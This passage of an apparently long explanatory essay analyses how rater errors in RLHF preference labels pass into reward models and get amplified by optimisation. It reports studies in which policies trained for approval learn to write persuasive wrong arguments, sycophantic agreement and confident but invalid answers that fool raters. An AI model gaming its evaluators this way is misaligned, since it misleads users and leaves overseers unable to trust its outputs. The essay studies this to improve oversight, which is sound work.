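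Chandna and colleagues repeated the training under the general reward with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text explains why the original model failed to improve, but not by itself why it got slightly worse. They didn't test whether the newer model or the new prompts prevented the decline.

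The programming task had milder problems of the same kind. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed rewards were intrinsic to the design, because limited information is realistic in human evaluation. This is a fair point about the reward model, since a person with three minutes can't check a long passage either. It is less convincing for the policy, because a developer would normally let a model read the text it has to answer questions about. The original paper also presents its set-up as standard practice and doesn't mention the cuts.

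The re-run covered one of the three settings and included no human raters. It weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, though Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to do so. The original raters still accepted most of the wrong arguments from a model that had learned to sound right without having the answer. Their results come close to showing how raters respond to answers optimised purely for approval.

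It is also an extreme case. If the same raters had judged a model that was right 72% of the time, still accepting 74% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, their error rate would have been 38% instead of 48%, with no improvement in their judgement.

The study has other limits. The models were small and are now about three years old. The wrong option in each reading question was the one the most earlier readers had found tempting, so the task was designed to mislead. Raters also judged one argument at a time. A general readiness to accept arguments would partly cancel out in a preference comparison, because it helps both answers. It would bias the label only when one answer's argument was more persuasive than the other's.

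### Physicians and medical students

At an ordinary pace, a passage of about 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, so most people can't finish it in three. The raters on the reading task therefore lacked time more than ability, since people like them had set the gold labels without a time limit. The historian, by contrast, wouldn't understand the proof however long she had.

*A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (Kim, Chng and colleagues, 2026) compared people with different amounts of knowledge. The dataset pairs frames from videos of battlefield first aid with questions and answers. Two physicians and two medical students independently judged 88 of its items. Each item had a label for the treatment shown (such as a tourniquet or a chest seal) and up to three answers quoted from medical guidance. The table shows how often each person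 rated the label or answer fully correct.

| What they judged | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label for the treatment shown | 69% | 69% | 93% | 94% |
| Answer about official guidance | 74% | 91% | 95% | 76% |
| Answer that assesses the scene | 59% | 92% | 92% | 60% |
| Answer about how to do the procedure | 68% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

The students accepted 23 of the 30 treatment labels that at least one physician questioned. They seem to have accepted the proposed label unless something was obviously wrong with it, because they would have rejected many more if they had guessed whenever they were unsure. They also agreed with each other more than the physicians did (0.95 against 0.80 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a developer who judged raters by their agreement would have preferred the students.

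The physicians mostly doubted labels on scenes that showed only part of the treatment. Both physicians accepted 82% of the labels on clearly visible treatments but only 44% of those on partly visible ones. The frames often didn't show enough to distinguish two similar devices or two neighbouring steps. A student who had never confused the two in practice might not have realised there was anything to doubt.

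The other three rows of the table show no such gap. In each, one physician and one student were more lenient than the other two, and the raters differed mainly in how often they reported a "minor problem". This looks like personal style rather than a lack of knowledge. So the evidence for one-sided leniency comes from one kind of judgement by two students. All four raters were co-authors of the dataset, and there was no independent gold label to show that the physicians were right.

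Some outside evidence suggests that the questioned labels were harder. Five AI models recognised the intended treatment 79% of the time when both physicians had accepted the label and 65% of the time when both had questioned it. But the true difference could be anywhere from zero to 28 points, and harder labels aren't necessarily wrong.

AI judges were similarly lenient. Kim and colleagues had three AI models assess the answers about each scene. By majority vote, the models accepted 48 of the 49 answers that both physicians had accepted, but also 35 of the 38 that at least one physician had faulted.

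Raters who lack the knowledge to judge an answer may rely on its surface features instead. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed a group of evaluators through three rounds of judging answers from language models. They tended to treat dense writing and a large number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Despite this shared tendency, the evaluators differed in how much ambiguity they tolerated and what they considered good enough.

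### Specialists who disagree

Other studies report low agreement among experts on hard judgements, which is some evidence of random error. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers, from PhD students to faculty, compared AI-generated research ideas. When at least two of them judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.60, which implies much higher agreement and is hard to reconcile with the 56.8% figure unless ties were common.) In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, by Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), five experts ranked AI-written research reports and agreed 55.0% of the time, even though they spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three reports. The team also found that the depth of an expert's knowledge affected their assessments, so uneven expertise, rather than random error, may explain part of the disagreement.

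In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated the overall quality of AI-written research analyses, and the intraclass correlation of their ratings was negative. Two experts' ratings of the same analysis typically differed by more than the average difference between the two kinds of AI system being compared. The experts may still have been competent, because even excellent judges would show little consistency if the analyses were all about equally good.

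Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had two people and five AI models decide whether later papers had answered each of 90 research questions in astronomy. The two people agreed only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.17. The most capable models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but the models' agreement with the professional annotator was only 0.17 to 0.26. The models seem to have interpreted the categories in a similar way, which the people didn't share. Mao blames the categories, so some of the human disagreement probably came from unclear definitions.

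Experts can also differ in how much weight they give each merit. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied peer reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference. They worked out how reviewers as a group turn scores for contribution, soundness and presentation into an overall rating, then measured how far each reviewer departed from that pattern. Under a simplified model of the review process, they estimate that nearly 16% of decisions to accept or reject papers would change without these departures. Errors like these would shrink if each paper had dozens of reviewers, but papers have only a few.

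None of these studies had a gold label for quality, so we can't tell from them how often the experts were wrong. Low agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias either. Suppose raters can't judge the content at all, and a confident tone adds 0.8 to the log-odds that they choose an answer. They would choose the confident answer 69% of the time, so two of them would agree with probability 0.69² + 0.31², or 57%, which is almost exactly the agreement rate of the *Ideation Arena* panel. The researchers on that panel may well have had no such bias, but we can't tell from their agreement rate alone.

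*Ideation Arena* also reports that its ranking of systems stayed stable when the mix of evaluators changed. Individual votes were noisy, but the noise averaged out and left what the evaluators had in common, which could have been good judgement or a shared bias.

### Conditions that decide which error dominates

When a rater judges beyond their competence, random error usually affects a single label more than systematic error does. If the broken proof in a pair is the confidently written one, raters with the 0.8 lean choose it 69% of the time, only 19 points above the 50% expected from pure guessing. Averaging over more labels reduces the noise but not the lean, so even a lean of 0.1, which shifts choices by only 2.5 points, exceeds the noise in the average after about 400 labels on pairs that differ in the same feature.

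Preference datasets contain thousands of labels, so systematic error usually dominates in the dataset as a whole, even when it is hard to see in any one label. Random error dominates when raters' biases are very weak, when those biases differ in direction from rater to rater, or when the developer needs to judge one particular pair and has only a few labels for it.

The harm a lean does depends on whether the cue predicts correctness. Throughout the table, raters have a lean of 0.8 towards the confident proof and no understanding of the content. The only thing that varies is how often the confident proof is the valid one.

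| Share of pairs in which the confident proof is valid | Error of a single rater | Error of a large majority |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 10% |
| 69% | 43% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 58% | 70% |

The lean makes labels better than guessing when the cue is reliable, and collecting more of them helps, but when the cue favors the wrong answer, the majority does worse than a single rater. A single rater's error rises from 43% in the second row to 58% in the last, about as much as error rose under the task-specific reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that error can rise this much without raters becoming less careful or more gullible.

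Training for approval can change how well a cue tracks correctness, because it rewards persuasive arguments whether the answer is right or wrong. To test whether training itself was the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the same questions. The models became more accurate, and raters' false positive rate rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. Systematic error is therefore a greater concern when the answers come from a model that has already gone through RLHF. The same raters may seem more reliable than they are when they label answers from a model without RLHF, because its mistakes are often clumsy.

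Under short time limits, raters rely more on cues they can take in quickly. A rater with three minutes on the reading task could check a quotation or two, but mostly had to decide whether the argument sounded right. More time should reduce both random and systematic error for people who can use it, as it did for the untimed readers who supplied the gold labels. Extra time helps less when raters lack knowledge or apply different standards. Hwang and colleagues' experts still disagreed on nearly half of their judgements after most of an hour.

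Tools let raters check some things directly instead of relying on cues, and the remaining errors are then concentrated where the checks fail. The programming students could run code, and before the model's training they were wrong less often than the reading raters (31% against 41% to 43%, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison). After the training, their mistakes were concentrated on programs that passed simple tests. The same could happen with a search engine if raters only checked that a cited paper exists, since an answer could cite a real paper that doesn't support its claim. A tool reduces systematic error most when the model hasn't learned to pass the tool's check with wrong answers.

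The last condition is whether raters may abstain. Suppose on 100 pairs, raters know the answer to 40, guess on 40 and are misled on 20. If they must choose, about 40 labels are wrong, half from guessing and half from being misled. If they can abstain whenever they know they are guessing, 60 labels remain and 20 are wrong. The error rate falls from 40% to 33%, but all the remaining errors are systematic.

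Pay can in practice remove the option of answering "unsure". The programming students earned $9 for a fully confident verdict that was correct, $1 for one that was wrong, and $2 for "unsure". A student who thought the odds were even would expect $5 from claiming certainty and $2 from admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues set the payments this way to discourage students from choosing "unsure", and they warn that the confidence ratings aren't true probabilities.

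Abstaining also requires raters to notice that they don't know. When Wen and colleagues trained the reading model only to choose correct answers, its explanations became unconvincing, and raters tended to choose "unsure". Persuasive arguments may suppress that doubt. In Kim and colleagues' study, where all raters could mark a treatment label as unclear, the physicians did so for 20% and 23% of the labels, and the students for 3% and 1%.

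## What a reward model learns from each kind of error

A reward model can avoid repeating raters' mistakes, depending on whether those mistakes follow a pattern it can learn. In some experiments, a model trained on mostly wrong labels gives the right answer nine times out of ten, while in others the model ends up no more accurate than its labels, however many it trains on.

### The dispute over predictable errors

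In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In item 20, he argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts their errors. A system that learned the ratings perfectly would predict high scores for answers that cause raters to err. If it also maximised those scores perfectly, he says, it would kill the raters.

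Experiments can test the first half of this argument, which is about learning. The second half is about what happens when a policy optimizes the learned reward, which raises further problems.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* is a written dialogue about item 20, focused mainly on how far off the learned reward would be. One participant asks why a reward that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic, when it might only lose some value where it is wrong. The other replies that ratings can be wildly wrong in some situations. On this view, a reward model only has to be approximately right, but in every situation. The first participant accepts most of this but suspects that enough varied examples could pin down every important aspect of a concept. That could work if the examples are labelled correctly, but if the labels share an error, more examples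 will reinforce it.

One reply to Yudkowsky is that neural networks cope very well with wrong labels. It rests on an experiment with handwritten digits.

### A hundred random labels for every clean one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, a set of images of the digits 0 to 9. For every correctly labelled image, they added up to 100 images with random labels. With 100 added, only 11 labels in 101 were correct, but a small convolutional network classified 91% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, which contains photographs in ten categories, a larger network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

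The network combined labels across images that looked alike, much as a reward model has to combine labels across pairs. Most of the noisy examples were repeats of the same images, so the network could have relied on the most common label for each image. Rolnick and colleagues ruled this out by using a different image for every noisy label, which made essentially no difference.

The experiment worked because no wrong label was as common as the right one. Of 101 labels on images of a 4, about 11 said 4 and about ten said each of the other digits. With α random labels per clean label and m possible labels, the loss that training minimises is on average proportional to

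$$-\log \hat{y}_{\text{correct}} - \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log \hat{y}_k$$

where ŷₖ is the probability that the network assigns to label k. The first term pulls the network towards the correct label. The second is smallest when all labels get the same probability, so it makes the network less sure without favouring any wrong label. With ten digits and α = 100, the network does best by giving 11/101 to the correct digit and 10/101 to each of the others. Its first choice is then correct.

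Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the random labels roughly cancel out within each batch of training examples, while the correct ones add up. Larger batches did make their networks more robust. When they trained a network directly on the averaged loss above, which imitates a batch of unlimited size, its accuracy didn't fall as α rose.

The network needed more data when a larger share of the labels was random. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. In total that is 22,000 labels against 510,000, or 23 times as many. If independent errors average out, the number of labels needed should grow with the inverse square of the correct label's lead over the wrong ones. That predicts a factor of (51/11)², or 21.5, which is close to the observed increase.

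### What happened when one wrong label caught up

Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument point to another experiment in the same paper. Rolnick and colleagues added 20 noisy labels for every clean one and made some wrong digits more common than others among them. In one version, the most common wrong label was the digit that networks most often confuse with the right one, much as people mistake a 1 for a 7. They varied the imbalance from none to the point where the most common wrong label appeared as often as the correct one.

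The defenders say, reading from a graph, that accuracy fell from near 90% to about 50% at that last point. The paper's text gives no figure for the fall, but says that the networks are robust only while the correct label remains the most likely by at least a small margin. We would also expect a fall to about half, because a network that has learned that two labels are equally likely can only guess between them. The experiment stopped there, but if 7 had become the most common label on images of a 1, the network would presumably have learned to call them 7, and its accuracy on those images would have approached zero.

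The experiment shows that a huge number of wrong labels need not ruin a classifier. But its most striking number doesn't carry over to preference labels, because a digit can be mislabeled in nine ways and a pair in only one. If each pair had one clean label and 100 random ones, 50.5% of the labels would be correct on average, compared with 11% for digits.

The experiment also provides little evidence about predictable errors, because its noise could depend on which digit an image showed but not on the image itself. To imitate raters who are swayed by a confident tone, Rolnick and colleagues would have had to mislabel, for example, most digits written with a thick pen. Stroke thickness is visible in the image, so the network could have learned the exception along with the rule. The researchers acknowledged this limit, stating that they assumed wrong labels come from a random process and not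 from an adversary.

Some critics of Yudkowsky argue that labeling a fifth of all 1s as 7s is itself a regular, describable error, and that the networks evidently learned the digits despite it. That is true if we only need the network's first choice. A network trained on such labels gives 7 a probability of about 20% on images of a 1, which doesn't change how many of its first choices are correct. But a reward model outputs a score, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns every shift in probability into a shift in reward. In the earlier example, raters who add 1 unit for a confident tone still choose the better answer on most easy pairs, so a reward model trained on those pairs would rank nearly all of them correctly. It would also learn to add 1 unit for a confident tone, and would do so when scoring the two proofs.

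### Two datasets that are both 60% correct

Suppose each pair in a large set has one valid and one invalid proof, and the confident-sounding proof is the valid one in 60% of pairs. In dataset A, raters choose the valid proof with probability 0.6 on every pair, regardless of tone. In dataset B, they always choose the confident-sounding proof. Both sets of labels are 60% correct. The table shows how often a reward model trained on unlimited labels would prefer the valid proof, depending on which features it can detect.

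| Features the reward model can detect | Dataset A (random errors) | Dataset B (errors follow tone) |
|---|---|---|
| Validity only | 100% | 100% |
| Tone only | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 100% | 60% |

A model that can detect only validity cannot reproduce the errors in dataset B. It learns that valid proofs win more often than they lose, so it always scores them higher. A model that can detect only tone gets no higher than 60% with either dataset. Dataset A is better than dataset B only for a model that can detect both validity and tone.

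Real reward models are language models, so they can certainly detect tone and length. Whether they can detect a subtle flaw in a proof depends on the model, but the bottom row shows that this ability isn't enough. Even if a reward model is far better at number theory than the historian, that skill doesn't improve its predictions of her choices in dataset B, because validity adds no information about them beyond what tone provides.

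### Errors that a student can and can't imitate

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran experiments close to this imaginary one. They were studying how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, with a small model in place of the people. The small model (the supervisor) labelled a dataset, and a larger one (the student) trained on those labels. Burns and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the two the student closed:

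$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with gold labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the same student trained on gold labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. Students did especially poorly at predicting the preferences in OpenAI's ChatGPT comparisons, which is the task a reward model performs.

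An appendix to the paper describes experiments on how this depends on the errors. In the simplest one, the student was a linear classifier that judged answers to science questions from a list of numbers a language model had computed for each question. The supervisor was the same kind of classifier but used only the first part of the list, so the student could reproduce all of its mistakes. The student did hardly better than its supervisor. It also agreed with the supervisor's labels more often than those labels were correct, so it must have copied many of the mistakes.

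Burns and colleagues then flipped some gold labels at random until the full set was exactly as accurate as the supervisor's labels. A student trained on this set became substantially more accurate than the labels in it.

The third version of the experiment combined the two kinds of error. The team randomly flipped some of the labels from one of the restricted supervisors. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy was almost exactly what the supervisor's had been before the flips.

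In another test, on ordinary language tasks, Burns and colleagues flipped gold labels in several ways, always matching the supervisor's accuracy. In one version, they flipped the labels on the longest prompts, so the errors depended on a surface feature. Students fitted those errors much faster than the supervisor's natural ones. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training because they learned the signal and not the errors. With the supervisor's natural errors, students often improved at first and then began to copy them.

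In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's verdict, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The students then recovered an average of 0.002 of the gap, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. The students could presumably still have worked out many of the right answers, but repeating the stated verdict fitted the training labels perfectly.

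Errors in human labels are more predictable than random flips but less predictable than errors that copy a verdict printed in the prompt. A model can detect a confident tone as easily as a printed verdict, but the tone predicts a rater's choice only some of the time. Student models recover easily from random flips, but Burns and colleagues warn that such flips are a poor stand-in for human errors.

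Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did, which counts against Yudkowsky's view. If this held for human errors too, more capable reward models would copy them less. Burns and colleagues doubt that it will hold. A small model's mistakes come from its own limitations, and a large model may have no ready-made features that match them. But large models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including what people find convincing, so they should be much better at predicting human mistakes than a small model's. These experiments used models from 2023. More capable models may be better both at finding the right answer, which would make them copy rater errors less, and at predicting what a rater will say, which would make them copy those errors more.

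It is also hard to tell from a student's answers whether it has copied its supervisor's mistake, because both can get a difficult question wrong for the same reason. Even two models trained on gold labels would share some errors. The controlled versions avoid this problem by keeping accuracy the same and changing only which labels are wrong.

### When a student corrects its teacher

In the science question experiment, the student could reproduce every mistake its supervisor made. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that a student corrects its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere.

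One example is a very crude teacher that labels film reviews. It calls a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. It will mislabel, for instance, a positive review that praises a horrible villain. Its errors are systematic, because the same review always gets the same label.

A student that counts words can copy this teacher perfectly by giving large weights to those two words and ignoring the rest. Suppose instead that the student works from a summary of each review's meaning and gives most reviews the same label as their paraphrases. The positive review that mentions a horrible villain has paraphrases without the word "horrible". Some of these contain "incredible", so the teacher labels them correctly. To copy the teacher's mistake on the original review, this student would have to mislabel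 many of the paraphrases too.

Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the student's error. If the student always gives paraphrases the same label, and some further conditions hold, then

$$\text{student's error} \le D + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

Here D is how often the student disagrees with the teacher, and α is how often the teacher is wrong. The number c measures how well paraphrases connect the correctly labelled reviews to the mislabelled ones. At c = 1, any large share of the correctly labelled reviews has paraphrases among at least as large a share of the mislabelled ones. Rearranging the bound shows that the student is more accurate than its teacher if D is below 1.5cα.

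The experiment used IMDb film reviews. The student was a simple classifier that used summaries from a pretrained language model. The table gives the worst of five training runs.

| True verdict of the review | Teacher's error (α) | Student's disagreement with the teacher (D) | Connection (c) | Threshold for D (1.5cα) | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 12% | 0.85 | 14% | 4% |
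| Positive | 33% | 29% | 0.50 | 25% | 35% |

The student made less than half as many errors as its teacher on negative reviews, where the disagreement is below the threshold, but did slightly worse than its teacher on positive reviews, where the disagreement is above it. The comparison with the threshold is approximate, because real students don't treat all paraphrases alike and Lang and colleagues could only estimate c. The theory also doesn't cover groups of reviews that the teacher gets wrong at least half the time.

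Systematic errors can disappear in training, but only if the reward model ignores the feature that causes them. Suppose a paraphrase of a broken proof changes its tone from confident to hesitant. A reward model required to give both versions the same score couldn't reward the confident one for its tone. An ordinary reward model has no such constraint, and it will score them differently because raters' choices depend on tone.

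### Three kinds of random error

An experiment in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) seems to contradict all this. The paper reports that the rate of noise in preference labels affects the result but the type doesn't.

They trained a language model with 770 million parameters to summarise posts and, separately, to reply in conversations. It learned directly from preference labels, without a separate reward model. The gold labels came from a larger model, which also judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model. Gao and colleagues corrupted the gold labels in three ways:

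- flipping each label with the same probability;
- choosing at random in proportion to the gap in quality, so that most errors fall on close pairs;
- adding an independent random amount to each answer's score before comparing them.

At the same error rate, all three kinds of error did about the same harm. Raising the error rate by 10 percentage points reduced the win rate by less than 10 points when fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, but by 20 to 30 points when more than 40% were. Training still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong. The formula for random flips predicts roughly this pattern. Under that formula, the number of labels needed rises steeply as the flip rate approaches 0.5, so a large dataset can lose most of its value before the win rate falls sharply.

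But none of the three kinds of noise depends on a surface feature of the answers. In the first, errors are unrelated to the answers, and in the other two they depend only on how close the answers are in quality. All three are random errors, so the finding is that different kinds of random error do similar harm. Gao and colleagues intended the third kind to represent mistakes by reward models, but they drew the added amounts independently for each answer. A real reward model might instead overrate every long answer.

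The experiment couldn't have detected a bias shared by human raters, because the larger model that supplied the gold labels was trained on human preference labels.

### Reward models that learned from people

Human labels leave recognisable errors in a reward model. An early example comes from video games, where the true reward is the game's score. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compared reward models trained on labels from contractors with models trained on labels from a program that had access to the score. The contractors made their labels by comparing clips lasting less than two seconds.

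In the game Q\*bert, a character hops across tiles and changes their colour. The reward model trained on the contractors' labels missed fine distinctions, such as whether the character had covered one tile or two. Over a thousand steps, the learned reward still matched the score well. These small errors seem to average out over a long stretch of play.

In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the contractors' labels gave clearly worse results than the program's. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this mainly to contractors trying to steer the player. The contractors preferred clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and the reward model learned to reward that. In Montezuma's Revenge they also penalised dying, which the game's score doesn't do. Misplaced labels contributed too, because this game is very sensitive to labelling errors, so the study can't show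 how much of the gap came from each kind of error. The study also had few runs with human labels.

For language models, the best-documented example is length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, which contains technical questions, the answer with more upvotes is labeled better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one under instructions to be, for example, unhelpful, and that answer is labeled worse.

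| Dataset | Labels that favour the longer answer | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation between reward and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

WebGPT has the weakest preference for longer answers but the strongest correlation between reward and length. This is possible because the correlation depends on how much of the variation in reward comes from length. A reward model that learned only that longer answers win 55.7% of the time would score them only about 0.23 higher, but its scores would depend entirely on length. The model's 61.5% accuracy on WebGPT suggests that it had learned little besides length.

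Singhal and colleagues tracked a reward model's predictions for each training pair. For most pairs the difference in reward stayed close to zero, so the model learned little from them. It became confident on a small number of pairs, mostly ones where the label favored the longer answer. When it confidently disagreed with the label, it had nearly always given the longer answer the higher reward.

In those cases the reward model applied a rule about length that it had learned from the other labels, rather than copying the label it was given. When errors are random, a model that always prefers the more common choice is correct every time, even if only 60% of the labels are correct. In the same way, if raters prefer longer answers 56% of the time, the model prefers the longer answer every time. So a reward model's rankings can be more biased than those of the raters it learned from.

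Singhal and colleagues also trained reward models on data balanced so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so most of the first model's accuracy above chance had depended on length. Part of the fall may have come from having less training data, because balancing meant discarding some of it. On Stack, accuracy fell to 61.9% and the correlation between reward and length disappeared, which shows that the model could learn other features. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed (0.62), possibly because other features that the model rewarded tend to occur in longer answers.

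These results don't prove that the reward models were wrong to favour length, because the datasets have no gold labels. Only WebGPT's labels come from hired raters. The models are also small and old by current standards, and a larger one might have learned more from the pairs that were difficult for these models. But size alone does not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues found that a regression on 23 features predicted human labels almost as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Some of those features, such as truthfulness, are merits, but the comparison suggests that the predictable part of raters' choices can be described fairly briefly, as Yudkowsky claimed.

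### How random errors can favour surface features

Random errors shrink every difference in reward by a similar proportion, so with unlimited labels they would leave the balance between tone and validity roughly unchanged. With limited labels, they probably shift it towards tone. At a flip rate of 0.45, 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 100 clean ones. Raters choose the confident answer 69% of the time before the random flips and 51.9% after them, which is still nearly four standard deviations above one half, so the model can detect the preference. But the same labels are far too few to teach a model to recognise an invalid proof, unless it already can and only needs to learn that validity counts.

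As labels get noisier, complicated features are the first that a reward model fails to learn. Even when labels on a hard task are close to coin flips, the model may still learn whichever preferences for surface features the raters shared, because those take the fewest labels to learn.

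## What optimisation does with each kind of error

If systematic label errors teach a reward model a small preference for confident answers, training against it can produce a policy that almost always writes them. Small differences in reward matter more as optimisation gets stronger. Random label errors leave accidental mistakes in the reward model, and the highest-scoring answers tend to be ones whose scores those mistakes have raised.

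### How a small advantage grows

Shapira and colleagues analyse an ideal form of training, in which the policy reaches the best possible balance between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. That policy takes the starting model's probability of writing each answer and multiplies it by an exponential function of the reward:

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(\text{answer}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(\text{answer}) \times e^{\beta r}$$

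Here r is the answer's reward and β is the optimisation strength, equal to 1 divided by the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At β = 0 the starting model is unchanged.

Suppose 20% of the starting model's proofs are wrong but confident, and the rest are correct but hesitant. As in the earlier example, raters add 0.8 for a confident tone and 0.5 for correctness, so every wrong proof gets a reward 0.3 higher than every correct one. Each unit of optimisation strength then multiplies the odds of a wrong proof by e^0.3, or about 1.35.

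| Optimisation strength β | Share of proofs that are wrong but confident |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 38% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 99% |

Only 57% of raters would choose the wrong proof over the correct one. If the starting model wrote both kinds equally often, training at strength 1 would make the policy write the wrong kind 57% of the time, exactly matching the raters. Any higher strength exaggerates their preference. In practice it is often much higher. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used penalty weights such as 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, which correspond to strengths of 100, 10 and 5. (Reward scales differ between models, and real training usually stops short of the ideal policy, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the table.)

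The same process strengthens good preferences. If correct proofs had the 0.3 advantage, the share of wrong ones would fall from 20% to about 1% at strength 10. The sign of the reward gap therefore matters more than its size, because stronger optimisation can make up for a small gap but not for one in the wrong direction.

### When a behaviour grows

Rewards in the example are constant within each group, but real answers of the same kind get different scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the weight e^(βr) among the starting model's answers. In other words, answers that show the behaviour must have a higher average weight than the others. If a share p of the starting answers show it, the change in that share is

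$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

where m₁ is the average weight of answers with the behaviour and m₀ that of answers without it. In the example at strength 1, m₁ is 1.35 and m₀ is 1, which gives the rise of about 5 points.

The factor p(1−p) is small when the starting model rarely shows the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that stays confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is nearly immune, but this holds only for moderate optimisation. If one proof in 1,000 is wrong but confident, an advantage of 0.3 raises the share of such proofs to 2% at optimisation strength 10 and to 29% at strength 20.

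*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a pattern that fits this formula. Before RLHF, models falsely claimed that something had a desirable feature in 20.9% of cases where they had no information about the feature and 11.8% of cases where they knew it was absent. RLHF increased these claims more in the cases without information. The formula predicts a larger rise from the higher starting share even if the reward gap is the same in both cases, though the gap may well have differed.

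Because the weights are exponential, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others. Suppose all correct proofs score 1, while 95% of the wrong ones score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Wrong proofs score 0.15 on average, and at strength 1 their share falls from 20% to 15%. But their share is 42% at strength 2 and 97% at strength 4. A developer who tested this reward model with light optimisation would see the policy improve and have no warning that stronger optimisation would make it worse.

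Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy, by sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N, multiplies an answer's probability by Nq^(N − 1), where q is the answer's reward quantile (the share of answers it outscores). With N = 10, an answer that outscores 99% of the others becomes about nine times as likely, and a median answer becomes about 50 times less likely.

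Best-of-N uses only the ranking of rewards, so a tiny reward advantage for wrong proofs can have a large effect. If every wrong proof outscores every correct one, the method returns a wrong proof whenever the sample contains one. That happens 59% of the time with four samples and 89% with ten, whether the advantage is 0.3 or 0.003. When the rewards of wrong and correct proofs overlap, the effect is weaker and depends on the size of the advantage.

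### Which labels determine the direction

To find out where the reward gap comes from, Shapira and colleagues sort answers to a mistaken user into those that agree with the mistake and those that correct it. Only comparisons of mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, can show which group is better.

In a mixed pair, one answer agrees with the raters' mistake and the other does not. If the Bradley-Terry model can represent the raters' preferences and labels are unlimited, the gap in mean reward between agreeing and other answers equals the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, averaged over mixed pairs. Weak optimisation makes agreement with the mistake more common if this gap is positive and less common if it is negative.

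The agreeing answer's overall win rate isn't enough to predict whether optimisation will make a policy more sycophantic. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time on nine mixed pairs and 1% of the time on a tenth, where it is absurd. Raters choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But the log-odds of agreement winning are 0.41 on each of the nine pairs and −4.6 on the tenth, so the average is slightly negative, and weak optimisation would make the policy a little less sycophantic.

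If the Bradley-Terry model can't fit the preferences exactly, the bias in the labels has to outweigh the misfit to guarantee a reward gap in the same direction. Suppose all the true and fitted win probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%. An average log-odds of 0.3 then guarantees such a gap if the fitted probabilities are off by less than 2.7 percentage points on average. Shapira and colleagues also construct a case with four answers in which raters favour agreement (an average log-odds of 0.32) but the fitted reward slightly favours correction.

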